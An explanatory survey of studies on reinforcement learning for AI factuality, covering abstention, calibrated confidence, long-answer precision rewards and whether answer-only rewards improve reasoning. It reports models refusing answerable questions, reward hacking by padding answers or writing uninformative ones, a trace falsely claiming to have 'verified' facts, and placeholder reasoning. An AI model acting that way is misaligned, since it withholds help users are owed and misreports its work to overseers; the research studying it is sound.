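Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model's first token determined whether it answered or refused. On 500 easy questions outside the training data, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten updates. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% of these questions right. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. In a single run with a 7B model, the median fell just as quickly,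 then recovered after more than 6,000 updates.

This is strong evidence that the mechanism exists, but the researchers designed the mixture to trigger it and did not test refusals in free text. They suggest that *TruthRL* avoided the problem partly because its training questions were more answerable. The published figures partly fit this explanation. Before training, Llama gave more right than wrong answers on CRAG with documents, while both of Gao and colleagues' models gave more wrong than right answers on NQ.

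GRPO can also cancel out the penalty that developers choose for wrong answers. If seven of eight samples abstain and one is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65, whether the penalty is one point or nine. If the one answer is right instead, it gets +2.65. When attempts are rare, the model therefore learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, even if developers set the penalty to require 90%. Using the stated penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose as a GRPO reward would run into this problem. Dr. GRPO, which drops the division, preserves the size of the penalty.

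### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right, leaving the user or developer to decide which answers to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this. Their method, RLCR, subtracts a penalty called the Brier score from the usual point for a right answer:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

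Suppose a model's best guess for the year of Clara Voss's doctorate has a 30% chance of being right. If it claims to be certain, it earns 1 point when right and −1 when wrong, an average of −0.4. If it states 30%, it earns 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, an average of 0.09, the highest possible for this guess. In general, a model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right does best by stating $p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

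Without the point for a right answer, a model could earn the maximum score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness a weight above 1, because $p^2$ is almost flat near zero. Raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 5% adds only 0.0024 points under RLCR, compared with 0.04 under a right-or-wrong reward.

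In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model couldn't answer many of them reliably. They then tested it on ordinary HotpotQA and six other question sets. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers.

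| Training | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Right, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

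On HotpotQA, RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other tests, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse, while RLCR roughly halved the error. RLCR's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better. On the other tests, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time. For the right-or-wrong reward, this figure was 50%, the same as chance, because that model's confidence was near 100% for almost every answer. Training on maths gave similar results. On other subjects, the calibration error was 45 points before training, 49 after training with the right-or-wrong reward and 25 after RLCR.

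Most of the benefit came from the reward. RLCR models write a short analysis of their uncertainty before stating their confidence, but asking the ordinary model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34.

An average error of 21 points is still large. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model was right 12% of the time and its calibration error was 34 points, compared with 88 for the ordinary model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. On CommonsenseQA, where both models were right about 91% of the time, RLCR had the larger error (30 points against 9), because the ordinary model was always nearly certain and was usually right. RLCR's confidences were also not always coherent. Its total confidence in incompatible answers to the same question was close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded 100% on other tests, though by less than the ordinary model's did. *RL-ARC*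 (2026) extends the method by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

A model that states its confidence can still give a false answer. Annick Bricaud won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. When asked who won, the RLCR model named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, and the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. A developer can hide answers whose stated confidence is below some threshold, and can change the threshold later without retraining the model.

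Che and colleagues recommend this arrangement to avoid runaway abstention, because a model that always answers in training keeps getting feedback on its answers. When they trained their small model this way, the share of questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. They read confidence from the model's internal activations, so the result may not hold for confidence a model states in words.

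*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared changes to the reward with a separate component that decides which of a model's answers to release. Changing the reward brought no consistent gains in Qwen3-14B. The separate component did better than a calibrated confidence threshold on a score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. However, on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, it still scored lower than a system that never answered.

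## Experiments that reward accuracy in long answers

A model that doesn't know when Clara Voss was born can still write a good biography of her by leaving the date out. Reward training on long answers can therefore reduce errors one claim at a time, without making the model refuse the whole question. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work by using DPO to train models towards their more accurate answers, and *FLAME* later did the same. More recent experiments mostly use GRPO, which scores new answers throughout training and so gives the model many more chances to find ones that score well without being useful.

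### When only precision counts

Rewarding factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, encourages a model to write very little. An answer with a single supported claim already gets a perfect score. If an answer has $T$ claims and $F$ of them are supported, another claim raises the expected precision only if its chance of being supported is above $F/T$. Once every claim is supported, adding more can't raise the score and may lower it.

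A model can also keep its precision high by adding true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It correctly called Wildes an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding the number of correct claims would make this worse. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

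### Adding detail and relevance

To prevent both kinds of reward hacking, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues proposed a reward with three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

The first term is close to precision, and the second grows with the number of supported claims. $W$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and relevance.

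The table gives the sum of the first two terms for three answers.

| Answer | $F/(T+1)$ | $\log(1+F)$ | Sum, $\lambda=0$ | Sum, $\lambda=0.01$ | Sum, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim, correct | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Fifty claims, all correct | 0.98 | 3.93 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.37 |
| Fifty claims, half correct | 0.49 | 3.26 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also halves the score of a one-claim answer. Adding a claim raises this score on average if the claim's chance of being supported is above $F/(T+1)$. That threshold is 50% after one correct claim and 91% after ten, so the model has a reason to keep writing while it is fairly sure of its facts. The detail term strengthens this incentive. At $\lambda=0.1$, an answer with fifty claims, half of them false, scores well above an answer with a single true claim.

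The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the most precise of its own ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more. They tested it on six sets of factual requests, including biographies and questions from real users. They used VeriScore to count the claims and GPT-4o to compare each answer with the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
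|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

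The paper presents a three-part reward, but its main result comes from a version that uses only precision and relevance, without the detail term. This version lowered the share of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points, increased the number of supported claims by 23%, and kept the answers about as helpful as before.

Rewarding precision alone reduced the average answer only from about 46 claims to 40, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator. The number of supported claims rose, but the answers became less helpful. Adding a small reward for detail raised both precision and the number of supported claims, giving the best factual scores, but GPT-4o rated the answers even lower. The researchers found that these answers contained more general statements that were true but not very relevant.

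DPO reached almost the same precision as GRPO but did much worse on helpfulness. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues attribute the difference to both GRPO's reward and its use of fresh answers. Judging by the table, the reward's relevance term seems to matter more than the fresh answers, since GRPO without that term scored 43.5% on helpfulness, only about six points above DPO.

In one example of the kind of error that training removed, the untrained model was asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York and listed the philosopher W. V. O. Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model named no staff and gave mostly general information about the hospital's history and services. Its reasoning trace also contained a claim to have "verified" the hospital's address before, although the model had no way to look anything up.

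### One error loses the whole reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* takes a simpler approach, the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). For each training question, Chen, Asai and colleagues stored up to ten web pages in advance. A language model then compares the whole answer with the eight most relevant passages. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

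They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and several alternatives. The middle columns below give the share of claims not supported by evidence in biographies and in answers to WildHallucinations, a test about people, places and other subjects. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a fixed competitor's, after correcting for length.

| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Average | AlpacaEval |
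|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Reward from an LLM judge of overall quality | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The fall from 76.2% to 45.8%, which the paper's introduction gives as the result for long answers, covers only biographies. Averaged over both tests, biographies and WildHallucinations, the rate fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Binary RAR beat the VeriScore reward by six points on biographies and practically matched it on WildHallucinations. The two rewards differed more on AlpacaEval, where scores fell by 1.4% with Binary RAR and by 22.8% with VeriScore.

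This comparison doesn't show that Binary RAR would beat Meta's full reward, because its VeriScore reward was only the share of supported claims, without a relevance term. Meta's experiment also found that rewarding precision alone makes answers less helpful. The general LLM judge had the opposite problem. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, and training on its scores increased hallucination.

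Binary RAR made biographies much shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. The model also wrote shorter answers on AlpacaEval and won about as often as before.

A version with a KL coefficient of 0.001 learned to write brief, uninformative answers, but tripling the coefficient prevented this. In the main experiments, 0.001 was enough for the 8B model, while the 4B model needed 0.003. The researchers also stopped training early if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of ten general benchmarks. They used the same benchmarks as evidence that Binary RAR preserves general abilities, so part of that stability comes from choosing when to stop. Even with early stopping, the VeriScore version lost 22.8% on AlpacaEval after 1,000 training steps instead of the usual 2,000.

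Answers still became less helpful when the researchers made the reward binary by giving 1 point for any VeriScore above 0.5. They had similar trouble with a 0–10 rating of the whole answer, because the model learned to write in a style that the rater favoured. Binary RAR's advantage seems to come from judging the whole answer and giving it a strict yes-or-no score.

### Binary RAR on short questions

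Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer because that answer doesn't contradict any document. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested the trained 8B model on PopQA and GPQA, prompting it to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. These are drops of 44.4 and 21.7 percentage points, which the paper's summary reports as percentages. In relative terms, wrong answers fell by 62% and 43%.

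The model abstained on 55% of PopQA questions and 28% of GPQA questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40% on PopQA and from 49% to 61% on GPQA. Correct answers fell as a share of all questions, by about two points on PopQA and five on GPQA. When a different prompt required it to guess, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers. The two PopQA results suggest it would have answered only about one in twenty of the skipped questions correctly.

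Binary RAR relies on the KL penalty to stop the model from always abstaining, and these results show that this can work in practice.

### The cost of an all-or-nothing reward

An all-or-nothing reward puts strong pressure on a model to write less when answers are long, because each added claim lowers the chance of an error-free answer unless the claim is certain to be true. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is free of errors 59% of the time, and one with twenty claims only 12% of the time.

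A KL penalty limits this shortening but doesn't remove it. Suppose half of the starting model's answers contain five claims and the other half contain twenty. Dymetman's filtered model, which keeps only the answers without errors, would give a five-claim answer 83% of the time. Without a KL penalty, nothing keeps the answers from getting shorter.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models under roughly these conditions. They removed the KL penalty and gave an answer a point only if evidence supported every claim in it. This is stricter than Binary RAR, which accepts claims that the documents don't mention. They expected answers with little information to be a problem and subtracted up to 0.2 points for them. This penalty was weak, because cutting an answer to the minimum still increased the expected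 reward if it raised the chance of earning the point by more than 20 percentage points.

The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on three tests. FACTS Grounding requires answers based on a supplied document, LongFact requires several paragraphs about a subject, and FActScore requires biographies. The numbers of correct and wrong claims were calculated from the reported totals and accuracy.

| Test | Claims per answer | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
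|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| FActScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |

On biographies, where most claims had been wrong, the shorter answers contained more correct information than the longer ones. On LongFact, where the model was already about 90% accurate, the shorter answers omitted six correct claims to avoid two wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use, but the rise in precision from 90% to 97% doesn't reflect the missing facts.

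The share of biographies without any error also rose, from 5% to 44%. This figure overstates the model's accuracy because an answer with no claims counts as correct. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model had declined to write roughly 30% of the biographies.

They tried two other ways to keep the detail. In one, an LLM judge awarded a point if the answer was more informative than the untrained model's. This barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge penalized errors in the longer answers. In the other, the reward grew with the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer. Answers became longer, but this method had the lowest accuracy of the three on all three tests.

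Wang and colleagues also compared the all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the share of supported claims. Rewarding the share led to slightly better claim-level accuracy and made little difference otherwise. Chen, Asai and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear advantage for a binary reward, but mostly in helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues didn't measure in this comparison.

### Rewarding what an answer should contain

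A reward for the number of claims doesn't distinguish important facts from padding, but a checklist of the facts that a good answer should include can.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built their checklists from what the model already knew.

1. The base model answered each question eight times.
2. Other models extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia.
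3. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, became the checklist.
4. The supported and refuted claims also served to train a small reward model that judges truth without looking anything up.

During training, an answer earned points for covering the checklist correctly and for containing claims that the reward model classified as true. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a set of questions about Wikipedia topics, and its recall column counts supported claims up to a target of 32.

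| Reward | Precision, biographies | Precision, LongWiki | Recall, LongWiki | Preferred to the base model, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 44% | 66% | – |
| Checklist only | 49% | 42% | 68% | 95% |
| Truth only | 70% | 72% | 37% | 37% |
| Both | 61% | 55% | 68% | 95% |

Rewarding truth alone nearly halved recall, while the combined reward raised precision and kept the detail. The 95% preference was over a base model that hadn't been trained to hold a conversation, which makes it less impressive. On Factory, a harder set of questions, the model trained on the combined reward won 66% of comparisons and the truth-only model won 15%. This method can't teach a model anything new, because every item on the checklist comes from the model's own answers.

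In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead built checklists, which they call rubrics, from what the question requires. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a list of required and optional points, and a third model merged the lists. An answer's coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points it includes, plus up to 0.2 for optional points if it includes every required one.

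They combined coverage with a support score, which is 1 if a judge finds every factual sentence supported and 0 otherwise. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, averaged over two judges. "Supported" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences, and the last column is the win rate against a fixed competitor.

| Reward | Supported, FACTS Grounding | Coverage, FACTS Grounding | Supported, LongFact | Coverage, LongFact | Creative writing |
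|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 60% | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| Support only | 81% | 43% | 33% | 27% | 11% |
| Support, detail, relevance | 71% | 55% | 25% | 30% | 21% |
| Support, rubric | 61% | 72% | 19% | 32% | 18% |
| Support, rubric, relevance | 58% | 75% | 22% | 33% | 29% |
| Rubric only | 25% | 85% | 10% | 39% | 38% |

Rewarding support alone made the model more accurate but also halved its success at creative writing, where factual accuracy hardly matters. The model had evidently become more cautious outside factual questions too. Rewarding the rubric alone had the opposite effect. The rubric includes Voss's date of birth whether or not the model knows it, so without a penalty for errors, the model scores best by giving some date even when it has to guess.

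Combining the support, rubric and relevance scores with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 improved the results in every column. Because the reward adds the three scores, an answer with one unsupported sentence still gets some reward for its coverage, which gives the model less incentive to leave things out.

The third row is meant to represent Meta's reward, but it isn't a close copy. It replaces graded precision with the all-or-nothing support score and gives detail a weight of 0.1, while Meta gave detail no weight when training its main model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether rubrics would improve on Meta's original reward.

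None of these rewards helped Qwen3-4B write biographies from memory. After each kind of training, at most 1% of those biographies were fully supported, compared with about 10% before. The untrained model's figure may be wrong, since its coverage on this test was 39% and no trained version reached 5%. An error there would also distort the paper's average coverage, which Wang and colleagues report fell from 46% to 33% when only support was rewarded. Without this test, it fell only from 48% to 43%. A second model, a distilled Llama, showed a similar trade-off between support and coverage, although its numbers are inconsistent between the paper's summary and detailed tables.

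### Do the gains survive a different checker?

Meta's experiment used VeriScore both to reward the model and to measure the result, so the gains might not appear with a different checker. Chen, Asai and colleagues kept the final test more separate from training, and the average hallucination rate still fell by 24 points with Binary RAR and by 21 with the VeriScore reward.

Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that claim-level accuracy rose on both biographies and LongFact, though each test had only 100 questions. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B supplied the rewards during training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the answers with access to a search engine. Li and colleagues used no documents during reward training and still found higher precision when they checked the answers against retrieved evidence.

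In *Only Say What You Know* (2026), Luo, Peng and colleagues got a very different result. They trained several models with versions of Meta's reward and Binary RAR, then ran VeriScore with GPT-5 as the checker. The table gives average precision on five tests and includes their own method.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore-based reward | Binary RAR | Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
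| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 70.4% |

Precision barely changed with either reward. On biographies, Binary RAR lowered Qwen3-8B's precision from 31% to 30%, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported an increase from 24% to 54%.

The checker probably isn't the main reason for this conflict. The two checkers gave the untrained model fairly similar scores on biographies, so a 30-point gain should have shown up with both. Recall also changed little in the new experiment, which suggests that the retrained Qwen3-8B had learned less than the original. The cause is harder to identify for Llama. On the hard questions in Factory, the untrained model's precision was 22% in Meta's test but 59% in the GPT-5 version. Part of that gap may come from the SFT that Luo and colleagues first gave Llama to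 teach it to reason before answering. Scoring the original trained models with the GPT-5 checker would show how much of the disagreement comes from the checker and how much from the training.

Llama's combined score for precision and recall rose from 61.5 to about 68 with both rewards. Its precision stayed the same, so it must have been giving more correct facts along with more wrong ones.

Luo and colleagues' own method uses imitation instead of a reward. They first check each sentence of the model's reasoning with VeriScore and label it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to keep only what the reliable sentences support. The model learns to produce both the labels and the more cautious answer, so it can consider a doubtful fact in its reasoning without repeating it to the user.

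The gains of eight to eleven points are promising, but the test favours this method. GPT-5 both rewrote the training answers and judged the final ones, so the model may have learned to write what GPT-5 accepts. After a further round of training, in which a larger model corrected the smaller one's output, Qwen3-8B's answers were also 63% shorter than the untrained model's. Average recall fell only slightly, from 79.4% to 76.8%, but it doesn't count facts beyond a target number, so it can't show how much additional detail was lost.

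## Experiments on the coherence of reasoning steps

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers could still make its reasoning sounder, because sound steps lead to right answers more often than unsound ones. Three teams tested this, and their findings seem to disagree. One team found that reasoning became more correct, and another found that it contained fewer errors. The third found that on many tasks the answer depended less on the reasoning than before training.

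### Why rewarding answers could improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that GRPO with a final-answer reward favours correct reasoning under two assumptions. Let $p$ be the share of a model's reasoning traces that are correct, meaning accurate and complete. Let $a$ be the chance that a correct trace ends in a right answer, and $b$ the chance that a flawed one does. The theorem assumes that $a$ is greater than $b$, and that each group of sampled answers is large and contains both right and wrong ones. The average advantages are then

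$$\frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma} \;\text{ for correct traces}, \qquad -\frac{p\,(a-b)}{\sigma} \;\text{ for flawed traces}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. This is a case of Shapira and colleagues' covariance condition, since the covariance between correct reasoning and the reward is $p(1-p)(a-b)$.

Suppose that 30% of traces are correct, and that 90% of the correct ones but only 20% of the flawed ones reach the right answer. The average advantage is then about +1.00 for correct traces and −0.43 for flawed ones. But every trace that reaches the right answer gets +1.20, even if its reasoning is flawed.

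The theorem is about the share of all traces that have correct reasoning, so it doesn't show that right answers will rest on correct reasoning more often. In the example, 41% of traces end in a right answer, and 66% of those have correct reasoning. The policy that maximizes the reward on a single question multiplies the probability of every trace with a right answer by the same factor, whatever its reasoning, so the figure stays at 66%. Correct reasoning can rise from 30% of all traces to 66%, but by then every answer is right and the reward can't increase further.

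Wen, Liu and colleagues expect $b$ to fall during training, which would let correct reasoning continue to become more common. On a single question $b$ rises instead, because the flawed traces that survive are the ones with right answers. Any further improvement has to come from training on many questions. A shortcut that works on one question will often fail on others, so training could discourage it, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does. The researchers also acknowledge that the reward may reinforce a bias from pretraining that happens to produce right answers.

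### Counting only well-reasoned answers

When researchers take many samples per question, a base model often matches or beats its reward-trained version on pass@k. One interpretation is that training only makes the model find answers more efficiently. Wen, Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the base model's extra successes are lucky, so they propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if its reasoning is correct too. If $D$ of $G$ sampled responses meet both conditions, the score for a question is

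$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

CoT-Pass@$K$ is the probability that $K$ responses drawn from the $G$ samples include at least one with a right answer and correct reasoning. If four of eight responses have the right answer but only one of those has correct reasoning, Pass@2 is 79% and CoT-Pass@2 is 25%.

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on maths problems with a final-answer reward. On the AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for all values of K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised their answers. The trained model's advantage was smaller on two easier maths tests, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics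 problems and answers in varied formats.

An 8-billion-parameter model checked the reasoning in each trace several times, and the researchers reviewed some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. Judging errors matter a lot at large K, because one wrongly accepted trace among 1,024 is enough to count as a success. However, the trained model also scored well when a trace had to pass every check.

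CoT-Pass@K can rise simply because more answers are right, so the share of right answers that have correct reasoning is more informative. Wen, Liu and colleagues tracked this share when they repeated the training. It began rising in the first steps and continued to rise slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but many of these responses still contained flawed reasoning.

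### Coherent steps and valid arguments

*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a valid reasoning trace, which is logically sound as a whole, from a coherent one, which has no detectable errors in its steps. The researchers measured only coherence because nobody can formally verify ordinary maths solutions at scale. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K's school maths problems. GPT-4o then translated each solution into formal logic and checked it for four kinds of error: false premises, misapplied rules, arithmetic mistakes and a badly formatted final answer.

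A solution can fail the check for leaving out a step, even if its answer is correct. In one example, Alice buys 3,600 acorns for nine times the $6,000 that Bob pays. A solution that computes her total as $54,000 and then gives the price as $15 per acorn fails because it doesn't write out the division.

On problems that both models solved, the trained model's reasoning was more coherent than the base model's, with up to 96% of its solutions free of detected errors. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its solutions were coherent, compared with 0% for the base model. This second comparison is less useful because the researchers counted a solution as coherent only if its answer was right, so the base model could only score 0%.

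The judge's verdicts matched human labels only 57.8% of the time. The test set contained 100 solutions without errors and 25 for each kind of error, so a judge that never found an error would have scored 50%. The improvement may be real, but this judge can't measure it well. The experiment also can't support the claim that training makes steps coherent without making answers correct, because it gave wrong answers no credit for coherence.

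### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A model may not have used its reasoning trace to choose its answer, even if the trace is flawless. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both whether the model uses its trace and whether a reader could follow the trace to the answer.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures use. The researchers cut the trace off after each token $k$, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it gave after the full trace of $T$ tokens. They then compute

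$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Take a trace with four steps and, for simplicity, cut it only at the end of each step. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% at every cut, CIR is 0, which means the model had made up its mind before it began to reason. If the probability is 10% after each of the first three steps and 90% after the last, CIR is about 0.40 (with base-2 logarithms).

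Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the trace is clear enough to lead a reader to the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise. Suppose the question asks for the area of a room that is 4 metres by 5. The trace "multiply 4 by 5" scores 1 because it leads to 20 either way, but "multiply the length by the width" scores 0 because the dimensions appear only in the question.

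They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on 40 tasks, most of them puzzles or manipulations of text, numbers and grids. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the other tasks.

On many of these tasks, the model didn't need its reasoning. The researchers repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this model scored about five points higher on average than the one that reasoned. On the remaining tasks, the model that reasoned scored 18 points higher. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on the number puzzle futoshiki ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

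The first of two remedies that worked was to train the model to imitate reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, without seeing the final answers, before reward training. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, 64 example traces raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4, and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Final accuracy also rose, from about 30% without any examples to 50–63% with the larger sets.

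The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer and needs no expert traces. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy was about the same as with ordinary reward training. A model could exploit the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, but SR still rose when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before scoring. These rewards didn't reliably help on tasks where the model initially almost never succeeded.

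### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | Tasks | What counts as good reasoning | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Liu and colleagues | 32B | Competition maths | The whole trace is correct and so is the answer | Better on the hardest tests |
| Samineni and colleagues | 0.5B | School maths | No detected errors, and the answer is right | Better |
| Yu and colleagues | 3B | 40 varied tasks | The answer depends on the trace, or a reader can recover it | Worse on nearly half the tasks |

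The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement. When Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the hardest problems of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The traces also became longer and more detailed. All three studies therefore found improvement on maths tasks. A final-answer reward seems to improve reasoning when the model has to reason to reach the answer. Otherwise, the reward does nothing to keep the trace useful.

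Model size may also matter. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5B model ended with low scores on most tasks, while a 7B model's SR generally rose.

The definitions also measure different things. Neither CIR nor SR measures whether a step is valid. A model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes could score well on both, because its answer depends on that step and a reader can repeat it. That trace would fail under CoT-Pass@K, but a correct derivation by a model that had already memorised the answer would pass, even though its CIR would be close to zero.

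### Right answers from flawed steps

Other experiments cast doubt on whether reward training makes right answers more likely to rest on sound reasoning, even in maths. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a final-answer reward and used a larger model to look for invalid steps in solutions with right answers. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with a flawed step stayed at around 30%. The single-question calculation predicts this result if nothing carries over between questions. Wen, Liu and colleagues did see an improvement with similar training data, but they used a larger model and a different judge.

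How often a right answer rests on flawed reasoning also depends on the form of the question. After the same kind of training, a 32B model had flawed reasoning behind 15.5% of its right answers on AIME 2024 and 45.7% of those on GPQA, a multiple-choice test where it could guess.

Models can also reach the right answer despite a bad step on competition problems, which rarely offer a list of options. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4B model with a final-answer reward and sorted such solutions by type. Some generalized a rule after testing it on a few cases, and others divided by a quantity without checking that it wasn't zero. In a "miracle step", the right result suddenly appeared after a derivation that didn't lead to it.

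To see where these results came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. They suspect that the model had memorised some answers during pretraining. They acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation, but a model that can recall an answer can get it right without a valid derivation.

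Models may also learn little from answers they get right by luck. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied maths problems that three small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. Of the problems the models solved at least once during training, they never got better at roughly half, even though their right answers had earned rewards. Adjusting the samples so that each problem always had one right answer among eight didn't help, and neither did removing the KL penalty.

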